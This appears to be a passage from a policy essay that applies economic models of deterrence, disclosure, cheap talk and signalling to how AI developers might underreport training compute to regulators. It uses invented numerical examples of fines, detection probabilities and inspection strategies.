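Suppose a company estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 60-day run and sends no notice, and the Commission later establishes that the true total was 1.17 × 10²⁵. The difference of 2.7 × 10²⁴ could have arisen in four ways:

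- **Measurement.** The company took its utilisation figure from a sample of chips that happened to be slower than the rest.
- **Forecasting.** The company expected 35 per cent utilisation, but its engineers improved the software early in the run and the average rose to nearly 46 per cent.
- **Legal definition.** The company counted the run correctly but left out 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that it had used to generate private training data, because it thought of this as preparation.
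- **Deliberate choice.** The company expected 46 per cent from the start and wrote down 35 to stay below the threshold.

The Commission would see the same wrong figure in each case and would need different records to identify each cause. It would find a measurement error in the chip logs. To tell an honest forecast from a deliberate choice, it would need documents from before the run, such as test results and emails about the expected speed. Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, yet this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

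Mistakes about the legal definition would be easier to find if companies reported each activity separately. Casper and colleagues propose that companies itemise their reports, describing every stage of data preparation, training and testing, showing the calculation for each, and justifying any estimates or omissions. If a company had generated private data but its report had no entry for it, an official could ask why. Itemised reports would be less useful against a company that lies about its utilisation, since a false figure looks the same in a detailed report as in a short one. They would also give regulators more commercially sensitive information to protect.

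Companies have no common standard for counting compute yet. Casper and colleagues found only two published sets of guidelines, the Commission's draft and a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The brief excludes the compute used to train parent models, as the Commission's final version now does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the regimes it compared all rely on figures from the companies themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

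### How accurate outside estimates are

Outsiders such as Epoch AI use the same two formulas but have to guess some of the inputs. Someone who knew that the company had used 5,000 H100s for 60 days, but didn't know the utilisation, could say only that the total was probably between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range would leave out the compute used to generate the private synthetic data, because outsiders rarely know how much of it a company generated.

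No published study seems to compare outside estimates with totals that developers later disclosed. Such a study would have little data, since developers rarely publish their training compute and often don't explain how they calculated it. The average gap of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found is between two methods that both use the developer's own information, so it is weak evidence of how accurately outsiders can estimate compute without that information. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed within a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some inputs. That is encouraging, but both estimates could still be wrong, for example if neither includes synthetic data.

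The best available test is still Epoch AI's check of its test-score method, which had an average error of a factor of 2.2. If an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP were wrong by that much, the true figure would be about 9 × 10²⁴ or 4.4 × 10²⁵. Since 2.2 is an average, some estimates will be further off. An estimate based on test scores must therefore be well above 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold, to be good evidence that a company should have notified the Commission.

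## When a firm gains by misreporting

Outside estimates are so rough that a company near a threshold can hope to avoid detection if it stays silent or reports a figure it knows is too low. Whether it gains depends on how much it would lose by reporting honestly, how likely the regulator is to find out, and what the regulator would do about it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, mostly those made by criminals, taxpayers and salesmen.

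### What an honest report costs

Filing the report costs little, but a company that reports a large enough model takes on safety duties. These duties require staff and outside experts, and they can delay a release while competitors sign customers.

A firm's report to a regulator may also leak. Sastry and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their training compute secret. The figure would help competitors and rival governments estimate the investment needed to match a model. Some companies show such details to only a few employees, and each official who reads them makes a leak more likely. A regulator that collects plans from all the leading developers also becomes an attractive target for spies.

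A company also benefits from reporting honestly. Once it has notified the regulator, it knows which rules apply and can plan its release around them. If it keeps quiet, its liability grows because the EU backdates the duties, and an investor's lawyers may discover that liability.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion puts the cost of an honest report at €40 million. Of this, €12 million is for testing and paperwork and €18 million is profit lost to a six-week delay. The other €10 million reflects a 5 per cent chance of a leak that would cost €200 million. The company values legal certainty and good relations with the regulator at €10 million, so it would gain €30 million by misreporting. (These figures are invented, and no public source gives real ones.)

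### How likely detection has to be

Call the gain from misreporting g and the penalty F, and let p be the probability that the regulator detects the misreport and imposes the penalty. On average, a company that misreports makes g − pF. Honesty therefore pays when:

p × F > g

The maximum EU fine for this company is 3 per cent of its turnover, or €300 million. If the company would gain €30 million by misreporting, the expected fine exceeds the gain when the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. In California, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a company that gained $30 million would still be $29 million ahead after paying a single penalty.

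The EU's maximum fine depends on turnover, and so does the chance of detection the regulator needs:

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum EU fine | Chance of detection needed to offset a gain of €30 million |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 100% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 50% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 10% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 5% |

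The imaginary developer, with sales of $100 million, is roughly in the first row, so the threat of having to withdraw its model from the EU market should worry it more than the fine. The largest companies are probably harder to deter than the table suggests, because a delay costs them more and so they have more to gain by misreporting. If the company in the last row gained €60 million by misreporting, the regulator would again need a 10 per cent chance of detection.

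These are all maximum fines. If the Commission imposed half the maximum, the company with a turnover of €10 billion would report honestly only if the chance of detection were above 20 per cent. Fines are also paid late. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a €300 million fine due in three years is worth about €225 million today, which raises the necessary chance of detection to 13 per cent.

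Detection here requires the regulator to open an inquiry, find the missing compute, prove intent or negligence, and win any appeal. If the chances of success at these four stages are 50, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the company pays a penalty about one time in ten.

Other losses make honesty more attractive. If exposure would also cost the company €200 million in business, its total loss would be €500 million, and a 6 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter misreporting. The company might also lose what it gained, for example by having to carry out the tests it had skipped.

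### Crime and tax evasion

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first came out in 1968, put this reasoning in general terms. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. He writes the expected utility of an offence as:

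p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U measures how much the person values each amount. If the person cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, which is the same as g − pF.

People who dislike risk respond more to an increase in punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and people who like risk do the opposite. Becker cites the common view among judges that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and argues that if they are right, offenders must on the whole like risk. Executives who have risked their company on one very large training run might also like risk, though nobody seems to have measured this.

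Becker also asked how a government should choose between catching more offenders and punishing them harder. Detection uses up police and court time, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are neutral about risk, the government can deter them with the fewest resources by catching very few and fining them heavily. A 1 per cent chance of a €3 billion fine would deter the company in the example as well as a 10 per cent chance of €300 million. But €3 billion is 30 per cent of its turnover, ten times the legal maximum. A regulator that already imposes the highest fine it can must improve its chance of detection or reduce what a firm loses by reporting honestly.

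In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo used Becker's approach to study income tax evasion. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the authorities audit some people and charge a penalty on any hidden income they find. The taxpayer will hide at least some income if the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of an audit is lower than the tax rate.

Nearly all of the gain from underreporting compute comes from getting under the threshold, whereas each extra euro hidden from the tax authority saves a little more money. A company with a true total of 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to hide only 2 per cent, which looks like an honest error, but one with 5.4 × 10²⁵ has to hide more than four-fifths. Suppose the Commission has a 30 per cent chance of discovering either company's true total. It might then have a 90 per cent chance of proving fault against the company with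 the larger total but only 20 per cent against the other. The overall chances of proving fault are 27 and 6 per cent. If both companies face the same gain and fine as the company in the main example, only the one with the larger total reports honestly.

### Why silence can be informative

The discussion so far has assumed that the company can lie. But it can prove some facts about its training plan, such as the size of a chip contract or the date of a budget approval. If the company doesn't prove such a fact when a favourable one would help its case, the regulator has reason to suspect that the fact is unfavourable.

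*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this as a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can reveal or withhold each one. He can be vague, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom notes that the salesman could equally be a regulated firm and the buyer a regulator. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches a similar conclusion about sellers who can prove how good their products are.

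Suppose four developers plan training runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No law requires them to report their plans, but each can prove the size of its own. The regulator knows the four sizes but not which developer plans which run. It inspects a developer more closely if it believes that developer's plan is larger.

If all four stay silent, the regulator assumes that each has the average plan, 3.75 × 10²⁵. This overestimates the developers planning 1 and 2 × 10²⁵, so they come forward with proof of their actual plans. The average of the two remaining plans is 6 × 10²⁵, so the developer planning 4 × 10²⁵ now gains by coming forward too. Only the developer planning 8 × 10²⁵ is left, so the regulator knows its plan even though it stayed silent. A regulator that understands this can assume from the start that any silent developer is the largest.

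### When silence still works

The argument breaks down if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 for managers deciding what to tell investors. Suppose every 10²⁵ FLOP in the regulator's estimate costs a developer €2 million in inspections, while proving the size of a plan costs €5 million because of the risk of a leak. The two smallest developers still disclose their plans. The developer planning 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could lower the regulator's estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ by disclosing, but would save only €4 million, so it stays silent. The regulator can't tell it apart from the developer planning twice as much.

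Ronald Dye identified another problem in 1985. The other side may not know whether there is anything to disclose. A developer can prove that it has a plan but can hardly prove that it has none. Suppose disclosure is free again, half of all developers haven't decided on a run yet, and the rest are equally likely to have any of the four plans. Developers with the three smaller plans disclose them, but those planning 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP can stay silent and pass as undecided. If the undecided will eventually choose plans of average size, the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than half of what the largest developers are planning.

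Dye's problem is common in AI because companies can put off a formal decision. The imaginary developer could expect all along to extend its run by ninety days and not write this down until July. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring companies to confirm in writing that they have no plan, so that a company with a plan has to risk a provable lie if it wants to hide the plan. The American proposal of 2024 would have required this confirmation in some cases.

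The regulator also needs the legal power to assume the worst about a silent developer. A buyer can refuse to buy from an evasive salesman, but the European Commission can't classify a model as posing systemic risk merely because its developer said nothing. Companies therefore have less reason to come forward than Milgrom's model suggests. Silence may still help the Commission decide whom to question.

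### Statements about intentions

A developer can prove that it has rented 35,000 chips, but not that it doesn't plan to extend the training run. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed unverifiable statements of this kind, now known as "cheap talk". In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and can say anything without penalty. If their interests differ, the listener can't rely on precise statements, but vague ones may still be credible.

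Suppose plans are equally likely to be any size up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator sets aside enough staff to review a model of the size it expects. The developer wants a slightly lighter review, suited to a plan 10²⁵ FLOP smaller than its own. It doesn't want a much lighter one, because an unprepared regulator might delay the release.

If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer planning to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would claim 4 × 10²⁵. The regulator could correct for this by adding 10²⁵ to every claim, but developers would then subtract more, so no exact figure is credible.

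Now suppose the developer can say only "small" or "large", and both sides know the dividing line is 7 × 10²⁵. When the regulator hears "small", it expects 3.5 × 10²⁵, the middle of the lower range, and when it hears "large", it expects 8.5 × 10²⁵. A developer planning exactly 7 × 10²⁵ would like the regulator to expect 6 × 10²⁵, which is equally far from both estimates. Developers planning less than 7 × 10²⁵ therefore prefer to say "small" and those planning more prefer "large", so the regulator can believe either answer.

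In this version of the model, the number of different messages N that can be credible must satisfy:

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

b is the gap between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole range. Here b is 0.1, so two messages work (0.4 is less than 1) but three don't (1.2 is more than 1). If b were 0.02, five would work. If b were 0.25 or more, nothing the developer said would be informative. Reports from a developer that always wants the lightest possible review would also be uninformative, since it would say "small" whatever it was planning.

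If a form requires two significant figures for possible extensions, companies will therefore report precise numbers that deserve little trust. When no documents back up a statement, a regulator may learn just as much by asking companies to choose between two or three broad ranges.

Companies and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, which can make honesty easier. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) studied a sender who has information and a receiver who lacks it, who meet many times and can make voluntary payments. They found that complete honesty is always possible, but that vaguer reports are sometimes better for the two sides. If the receiver's decisions respond strongly to information, she is most tempted to break their informal agreement in extreme cases, and reports that group those cases together help her keep it. Regulators can't trade payments with the companies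 they supervise, so the result doesn't apply directly. But a regulator that overreacts to one alarming report can likewise expect vaguer reports afterwards.

### Making honesty pay

A regulator with a small staff should focus its audits on reports that a firm could gain by falsifying. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender must pay for an inspection to see how a borrower's business is doing. Under the best contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims it can't pay in full. Inspecting a borrower who has paid would be a waste, because that borrower has nothing to gain by lying.

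For compute, this means checking the companies that report totals just below the threshold, since those reporting totals above it have already accepted the extra duties. Suppose twenty companies estimate their training compute at between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator wants any company that underreports to face a 10 per cent chance of detection. It can inspect two at random if inspections always detect underreporting, or four if they detect it half the time. At €500,000 each, four inspections would cost €2 million, compared with €10 million for all twenty.

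The EU would struggle to do this because the Commission has no list of companies below the threshold to choose from. The regulator also has to keep inspecting even when it finds no misreporting. If the policy works, almost every company reports honestly and the inspections look like a waste of money, but companies that expect them to stop have less reason to stay honest.

Lower penalties for companies that confess can save on inspections, because the regulator no longer has to investigate those companies. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can offer such a discount without weakening deterrence. Suppose a company gains €30 million by misreporting and faces a 12 per cent chance of a €300 million fine, so its expected fine is €36 million. The regulator offers a reduced fine of €35 million to any company that confesses before an investigation begins. A company that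 has already misreported now does slightly better by confessing. A company still deciding whether to misreport would expect to lose €35 million to gain €30 million, so it reports honestly.

The discount for confessing mustn't be too large. If confessing cost only €5 million, a company could misreport in January, confess after the release in December and keep most of the gain. A company that made an honest mistake deserves more generous treatment, since it wasn't trying to gain anything. The AI Act has no fixed discount of this kind.

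Confidentiality directly reduces the cost of honest reporting. In the main example, a 5 per cent chance of a leak added €10 million to that cost. If better security cut the chance to 1 per cent, the gain from misreporting would fall from €30 million to €22 million, and a chance of detection just over 7 per cent would be enough to deter it. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators ask only for the information they need, use secure channels and limit the number of people who can see the reports. They also suggest technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have a similar tool, an "information barrier", which lets them verify facts about a warhead without learning its design.

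But confidentiality also makes misreporting harder to detect, because competitors, researchers and former employees can't point out errors in a figure they never see. If it cut the chance of detection from 11 per cent to 6 per cent, the company in the example would switch from honest reporting to misreporting, even with the smaller gain. The regulator could publish less sensitive facts, such as which companies have reported, and keep the compute figures and plans confidential.

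A duty to correct earlier reports helps regulators deal with misleading statements about intentions. Suppose the imaginary developer tells a regulator in January that its run will use 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although managers already expect to double it, and they formally approve the extension on 10 July. Without a duty to correct, the regulator would have to prove what the managers intended in January. If the developer had to correct its report within two weeks of the approval, the regulator would only need to compare the dates of the approval and the correction.

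The duty works only if prompt corrections are safe to make. A company that expects an investigation whenever its plans change has a reason to delay formal approval, or to agree on the extension in an unrecorded conversation. The regulator should therefore treat early corrections as routine and penalize only late ones.

### Licences that only compliant companies want

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) looked for rules under which companies that break a requirement choose to stay out of the market and those that meet it choose to enter. They call this the "perfect market outcome". The regulator in their model sees only evidence of how an AI system behaves, such as its errors on a test, and that evidence varies by chance from one sample to the next.

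Each company pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets the highest price the company may charge, which depends on how the evidence turns out and cannot exceed R. The scheme works only if every licence is worth at most C on average to a company that breaks the requirement, and at least one is worth more than C on average to a company that meets it.

This resembles Becker's condition, with the fee in place of the fine. If a licence pays R to any company that passes a test and nothing to one that fails, a non-compliant company has no reason to pay the entry fee C if its chance of passing is at most C/R. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used a fee of 15 and capped the licence's value at 250, so the test could wrongly pass at most 6 per cent of non-compliant companies and still deter them. The compliant company in that experiment earned a licence worth the full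 250, while the non-compliant one never recovered its fee.

Their main theorem states which requirements a regulator can enforce in this way. Each company's system produces a probability distribution over the possible evidence. A suitable menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

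For example, suppose a regulator requires a model to be more than 60 per cent accurate for both women and men. One model scores 90 per cent for women and 50 for men, and another scores 50 and 90, so both fail. But a company that picks one of them at random for every user scores 70 per cent for both groups and passes. The regulator has to offer this company a licence worth more than C. But the expected value of any licence to this company is the average of what it would be worth with each model, so it can't be more than C if the licence is worth no more than C with either. The regulator must therefore either let in companies with bad models or turn away one that meets the rule.

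Checklists often have this weakness because a company that fails any one item is non-compliant, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex, meaning that a mixture of non-compliant cases can pass. Singh and colleagues suggest either prohibiting these mixtures too, which rejects some compliant companies, or replacing the checklist with a single measure, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups.

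Singh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that companies are rational, maximise expected profit and don't coordinate. The guarantees apply to the decision to enter the market, before anyone has seen the evidence, so a non-compliant company can still get lucky. If a regulator defines non-compliance badly, it will enforce the wrong thing even if the menu works well.

The paper also doesn't cover compute reports. Training compute is part of how a company built a model, and the regulator in the paper sees only how the finished model behaves. To use the theorem, a compute regulator would need other evidence, such as chip logs or power readings, and would have to know how likely each reading was for a training run of a given size.

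The entry fee may still be useful to a compute regulator, because it takes money from companies in advance. Suppose the imaginary developer had to pay a deposit of €50 million when it claimed to be below the threshold, and would lose the deposit if the claim proved false. The deposit and the maximum fine would together put €65 million at stake, so a 46 per cent chance of detection would be enough to offset a gain of €30 million. But honest small companies would have to raise the same deposit. Singh and colleagues warn that schemes like theirs could make entering the market more expensive and strengthen the companies that already dominate it.

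## How firms can change their conduct to influence the regulator

Penalties for false reports don't deter a firm from distorting its conduct, for example by postponing a large chip order until after a review. Economists have modelled such conduct in job applicants, in companies that want to keep competitors out, and in centrally planned factories. It sometimes fools the other side, but it leaves people worse off even when it fools nobody.

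### Imitating a smaller firm

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can judge applicants whose ability it can't see. The employer can see some traits that applicants can't change, such as age, which Spence calls indices. It can also see traits, such as education, that applicants can acquire by spending money, time or effort, which he calls signals. A signal separates able applicants from the rest only if the able ones have to spend less to acquire it.

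In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1, but costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, so only the more productive workers get it. The employer's belief that workers with this much education are more productive turns out to be right, and nobody has a reason to change what they do.

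The size of a developer's chip contract is a signal in Spence's sense, because the developer can change it. A firm loses something by looking small only if it has a large training plan. But if such a firm gains more from looking small than it loses, it will do so, and the regulator won't be able to tell it apart from a firm with a small plan by the size of its contract.

Suppose there are 80 firms, and 24 of them (30 per cent) plan a large training run. An inspection costs the regulator €2 million and averts a loss of €10 million if the firm's plan is large. Escaping inspection is worth €6 million to a firm with a large plan, and looking small costs it €3 million. The regulator inspects every firm that looks large, since it spends €2 million to avert a loss of €10 million.

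If no firm imitated a smaller one, the regulator would have no reason to inspect firms that look small. Any firm with a large plan could then gain 6 − 3 = 3 by imitating, so all 24 would do it. But then 30 per cent of the firms that look small would have large plans. An inspection would avert an average loss of 3 and cost 2, so the regulator would inspect every firm, and the imitators would bear the cost of 3 without gaining the 6.

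The stable outcome is in between. The regulator is willing to inspect some small-looking firms and leave others alone only if an inspection averts exactly what it costs, which happens when 20 per cent of those firms have large plans. If m is the share of large-plan firms that imitate, then:

0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7) = 0.2

This gives m = 0.58, or 14 of the 24 firms. They in turn are willing to imitate or not only if the expected gain equals the cost. If q is the share of small-looking firms that the regulator inspects, then:

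6 × (1 − q) = 3

So q is one half. The regulator inspects 35 of the 70 firms that look small and, on average, finds seven of the 14 imitators.

| Case (80 firms) | Imitators | Inspections | Large plans missed | Total cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 large plans, imitation impossible | 0 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| 24 large plans, imitation possible | 14 | 45 | 7 | 160 |
| 8 large plans, imitation impossible | 0 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
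| 8 large plans, imitation possible | 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 |

With 24 large plans, imitation raises the regulator's cost from 48 to 160, the same as inspecting all 80 firms without looking at their chip contracts. The imitators gain nothing on average, because each comes out 3 ahead half the time and 3 behind the other half. Together they spend 42 on looking small.

If only 10 per cent of the firms plan large runs, all eight imitate firms with small plans. Inspecting a small-looking firm would avert an average loss of 1 and cost 2, so the regulator inspects nobody and each imitator gains 3. This changes when large plans make up 20 per cent of the total. A large plan is therefore easiest to hide when large plans are rare. Rasmusen (1997) found a similar range of outcomes in a model of an established company that can manipulate the profits a potential rival observes. The company always, sometimes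 or never imitates, depending on how much a monopoly is worth and how likely the rival thinks it is that the market is large.

In this example, making imitation more expensive reduces it only if the cost goes above 6. If looking small cost 4.5 instead of 3, the regulator would need to inspect only a quarter of the small-looking firms to make imitation unattractive. The same 14 firms would imitate, and more of them would escape. Reducing the cost of each inspection from 2 to 1 would work better, cutting the share of large-plan firms that imitate from 58 to 26 per cent and halving the regulator's total cost.

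These exact shares depend on both sides knowing all the numbers, which no regulator or developer does.

### Interfering with a measurement

*A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models an established company facing a newcomer that doesn't know how profitable it will be. The newcomer judges its prospects from its current profits, so the established company reduces those profits to make it leave. Because the newcomer already knows everything relevant about the established company, the established company is interfering with the newcomer's measurement of its own prospects, not pretending to be a different kind of company.

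Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, used the same idea for managers. A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and pay according to the talent they infer from it, so the manager works harder to look more talented. Employers expect this and subtract the effort. The manager still has to put it in, because anyone who worked less than expected would look less talented. Holmström compares this to a rat race. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, later fixed some errors in the mathematics, but the conclusions stayed much the same.)

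For a developer, suppose the regulator observes:

s = P − d + e

P is the size of the planned run, d is the distortion, and e is random noise, such as chips that the firm rented for an unrelated project. The regulator starts from the industry's average plan and moves its estimate part of the way towards what it observes, after adding back the distortion it expects. The weight w is the fraction of the way it moves, which rises from near 0 for a very noisy observation to near 1 for a precise one. If plans and noise are normally distributed, w is the variance of plans divided by the sum of the variances of plans and noise.

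Let k be what the firm gains for each unit by which the regulator lowers its estimate, and let the distortion cost the firm d²/2, so that each extra unit is harder than the one before. The firm chooses d to make k × w × d − d²/2 as large as possible, which gives:

d = k × w

Suppose the unit is 10²⁵ FLOP, plans and noise each have a variance of 4, and the firm gains €4 million per unit. The weight is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, so the firm makes its plan look 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP smaller, which costs it €2 million. The regulator expects this and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP back, so its estimate is right on average.

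The firm would still lose overall if it stopped distorting its conduct. The regulator would keep adding 2 × 10²⁵ to what it saw, and so would overestimate the plan by half that amount, or 10²⁵. The firm would save €2 million on distortion but lose €4 million because of the higher estimate.

Better monitoring increases the waste. If clearer data reduces the variance of the noise from 4 to 1, the weight rises to 0.8. Each unit of distortion then moves the estimate further, so the firm distorts by 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends €5.1 million doing so. The regulator's estimate still improves, with its typical error falling from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The clearer data may well be worth having, but the firm's extra €3.1 million in spending should be counted against the benefit.

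The regulator can correct for distortion properly only if it knows how much the firm stands to gain. Suppose half of all firms gain €2 million per unit and the other half gain €6 million. With a weight of one half, the first group distorts by 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second by 3 × 10²⁵. A regulator that adds 2 × 10²⁵ to every firm's figure will be right on average, but it will overestimate the first group and underestimate the second, which has more to gain.

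In Holmström's model, a manager's incentive to influence how employers judge their talent fades if talent never changes. If the first observation gets a weight of one half, the second gets a third and the tenth only an eleventh, so influencing the latest one achieves less each time. If talent keeps changing, employers have to keep watching and the incentive lasts. A developer's plans change with every model, so its incentive probably lasts too. The two cases differ in how much effort is wasted, because a manager's extra effort at least produces something for the employer.

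### Holding back today to avoid a stricter rule tomorrow

A central planner who sees a factory do well may demand more from it the following year, so managers learn to hold output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983; final version 1985) analysed it in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, using a model in which the planner can't see how productive a firm is. In the first of two periods, the planner offers a payment for output and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner then draws conclusions about the firm's productivity and sets new terms for the second period.

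If a productive firm reveals how productive it is, the planner sets terms in the second period that leave it no profit. If it produces as little as an unproductive firm would, it loses money now but gets better terms later. It therefore weighs the money it would lose now against the discounted value of those better terms. That value depends on the planner's beliefs, because a planner who is sure that a firm is unproductive offers easier terms than one who suspects it is holding back.

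A compute regulator could produce the same effect by lowering its threshold when training becomes more efficient, as the European Commission has the power to do. Suppose a developer finds a method that gets the same performance from half the operations. If it uses the method in this year's model, the regulator can see how well the model performs for its compute and may tighten the rule next year. Using the older method instead would cost an extra €6 million in chips.

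Suppose an unchanged rule is worth €8 million next year if the regulator has learned nothing and still suspects that a better method exists. If the regulator is convinced that no such method exists, it also relaxes other duties, and the value rises to €15 million. After discounting by 10 per cent, these amounts are €7.2 million and €13.5 million. The developer's choice then depends on what concealment costs:

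- **Up to €7.2 million:** every developer with the method hides it, and the regulator learns nothing.
- **Between €7.2 million and €13.5 million:** some developers hide it and others use it openly.
- **Above €13.5 million:** nobody hides it.

At €6 million, the developer goes on using the older method and wastes the chips.

The ratchet effect should be weaker for a general rule than for a target set for one factory, because any competitor that used the method openly could lead the regulator to tighten the rule for everyone. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the values of concealment fall to €3.6 million and €6.75 million. A cost of €6 million is then in the middle range, where some developers use the method openly. A regulator that tightens duties for one company because of what that company disclosed should therefore expect more concealment.

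Freixas and colleagues found that, in many cases, the planner should pay more for output in the first period than it would in a one-off deal, so that a firm loses more by hiding its productivity. The planner can even do best by setting terms that drive the unproductive firm out, because a productive firm can then no longer pass for it. An AI regulator is unlikely to want to drive out small developers to make the large ones easier to identify, but it could reward early openness, for instance with faster decisions.

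### Looking larger

A developer may benefit from looking large to investors, who may prefer ambitious plans, and to competitors, who may give up on a market if they expect to be outspent. *Advertising and limit pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988) models an established company that wants a potential competitor to know that its costs are low. The company charges less and advertises more than it otherwise would, as a company with even lower costs would if its costs were already known. All of its advertising brings in customers. A developer that wanted to discourage competitors might likewise order more chips and reserve more electricity than its plan required, and it would have some use for the extra.

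If investors and the regulator see the same chip orders, the developer's motives conflict. In the earlier example, the firm gains €4 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP by which the regulator lowers its estimate. If it also gains €6 million for every 10²⁵ FLOP by which investors raise theirs, and investors also give the observation a weight of one half, the distortion is (4 − 6) × 0.5 = −1. The firm therefore makes its plan look 10²⁵ FLOP larger than it is. If the gain from investors were only €4 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the motives would cancel and the firm would behave naturally.

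A developer can look large to one audience and small to another if they see different information. Announcing an enormous future model to the press takes almost no money or effort, so a regulator shouldn't treat the announcement as evidence of a plan unless contracts back it up. The regulator might still ask the developer why the announcement differs from its official notice.

Exaggeration wastes inspectors' time, but the regulator can tolerate a good deal of it. In the first example, ten firms looked large and had large plans. Up to 40 small firms could also make themselves look large before the cost of inspecting a large-looking firm exceeded the harm the inspection averted.

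### Proving restraint

A firm that plans only small runs may want to prove it, especially if other firms are imitating it. In Spence's model, the firm must do this by taking an action that a firm planning large runs would not find worthwhile.

Suppose lighter supervision is worth €6 million to any firm, and the regulator offers it to firms that give up the right to rent more chips for a set number of months. Each month costs a firm with a large plan €1 million and a firm with a small plan €0.5 million, since the second firm might have wanted more chips but probably wouldn't have. If the period is longer than six months and shorter than twelve, only the firm with the small plan gains by accepting, so the regulator can tell the two apart. At seven months, that firm pays €3.5 million and is €2.5 million better off. At eleven months, it pays €5.5 million and is only €0.5 million better off, and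 the regulator learns nothing more.

Spence found this in his model of the job market as well. In his example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 separates the more productive workers from the less productive ones, and higher requirements in that range only waste more. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays each worker the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5 units, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 minus an education cost of 0.75, or 1.25. A regulator that invites firms to prove their restraint should therefore set the lowest requirement that still distinguishes restrained firms from the others.

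*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means arranging in advance to be penalized for breaking a promise. A public promise does this if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The deposits discussed for compute reports would work the same way, except that the penalty would be the loss of money.

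Patell and Guest describe two problems that also apply to companies. First, the balance of power may shift, so that a penalty that looks large today is small compared with what the promise-breaker could gain later. An aggressive country could act with restraint until it was strong enough, then break its word. In the example above, a new discovery might make a large run worth €50 million to a firm that had agreed to pay €10 million if it expanded. Second, intentions change. A new chief executive may not share the restraint of the one who signed, even if the signer was sincere. A physical or contractual limit on the number of chips survives a change of management better than a promise does, although a contractual limit lasts only until the contract ends.

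### Evidence from French firms and American cities

Economists have measured how people respond to thresholds and inspections, which are much older than AI regulation. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, so a firm can avoid them by stopping at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) studied this in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on the whole population of firms from 1995 to 2007. They fitted an economic model to the data to calculate what firm sizes, productivity and welfare would be without the laws. They found that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would.

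The cost applies to the whole wage bill once a firm reaches 50 employees. If each employee costs €50,000 a year, a firm with 50 employees has a wage bill of €2.5 million, and 2.3 per cent of that is €57,500. The fiftieth employee therefore effectively costs €107,500, more than twice as much as the forty-ninth. The 2.3 per cent is an estimate that depends on a model's assumptions, but the example shows how a modest duty can strongly affect firms at the threshold.

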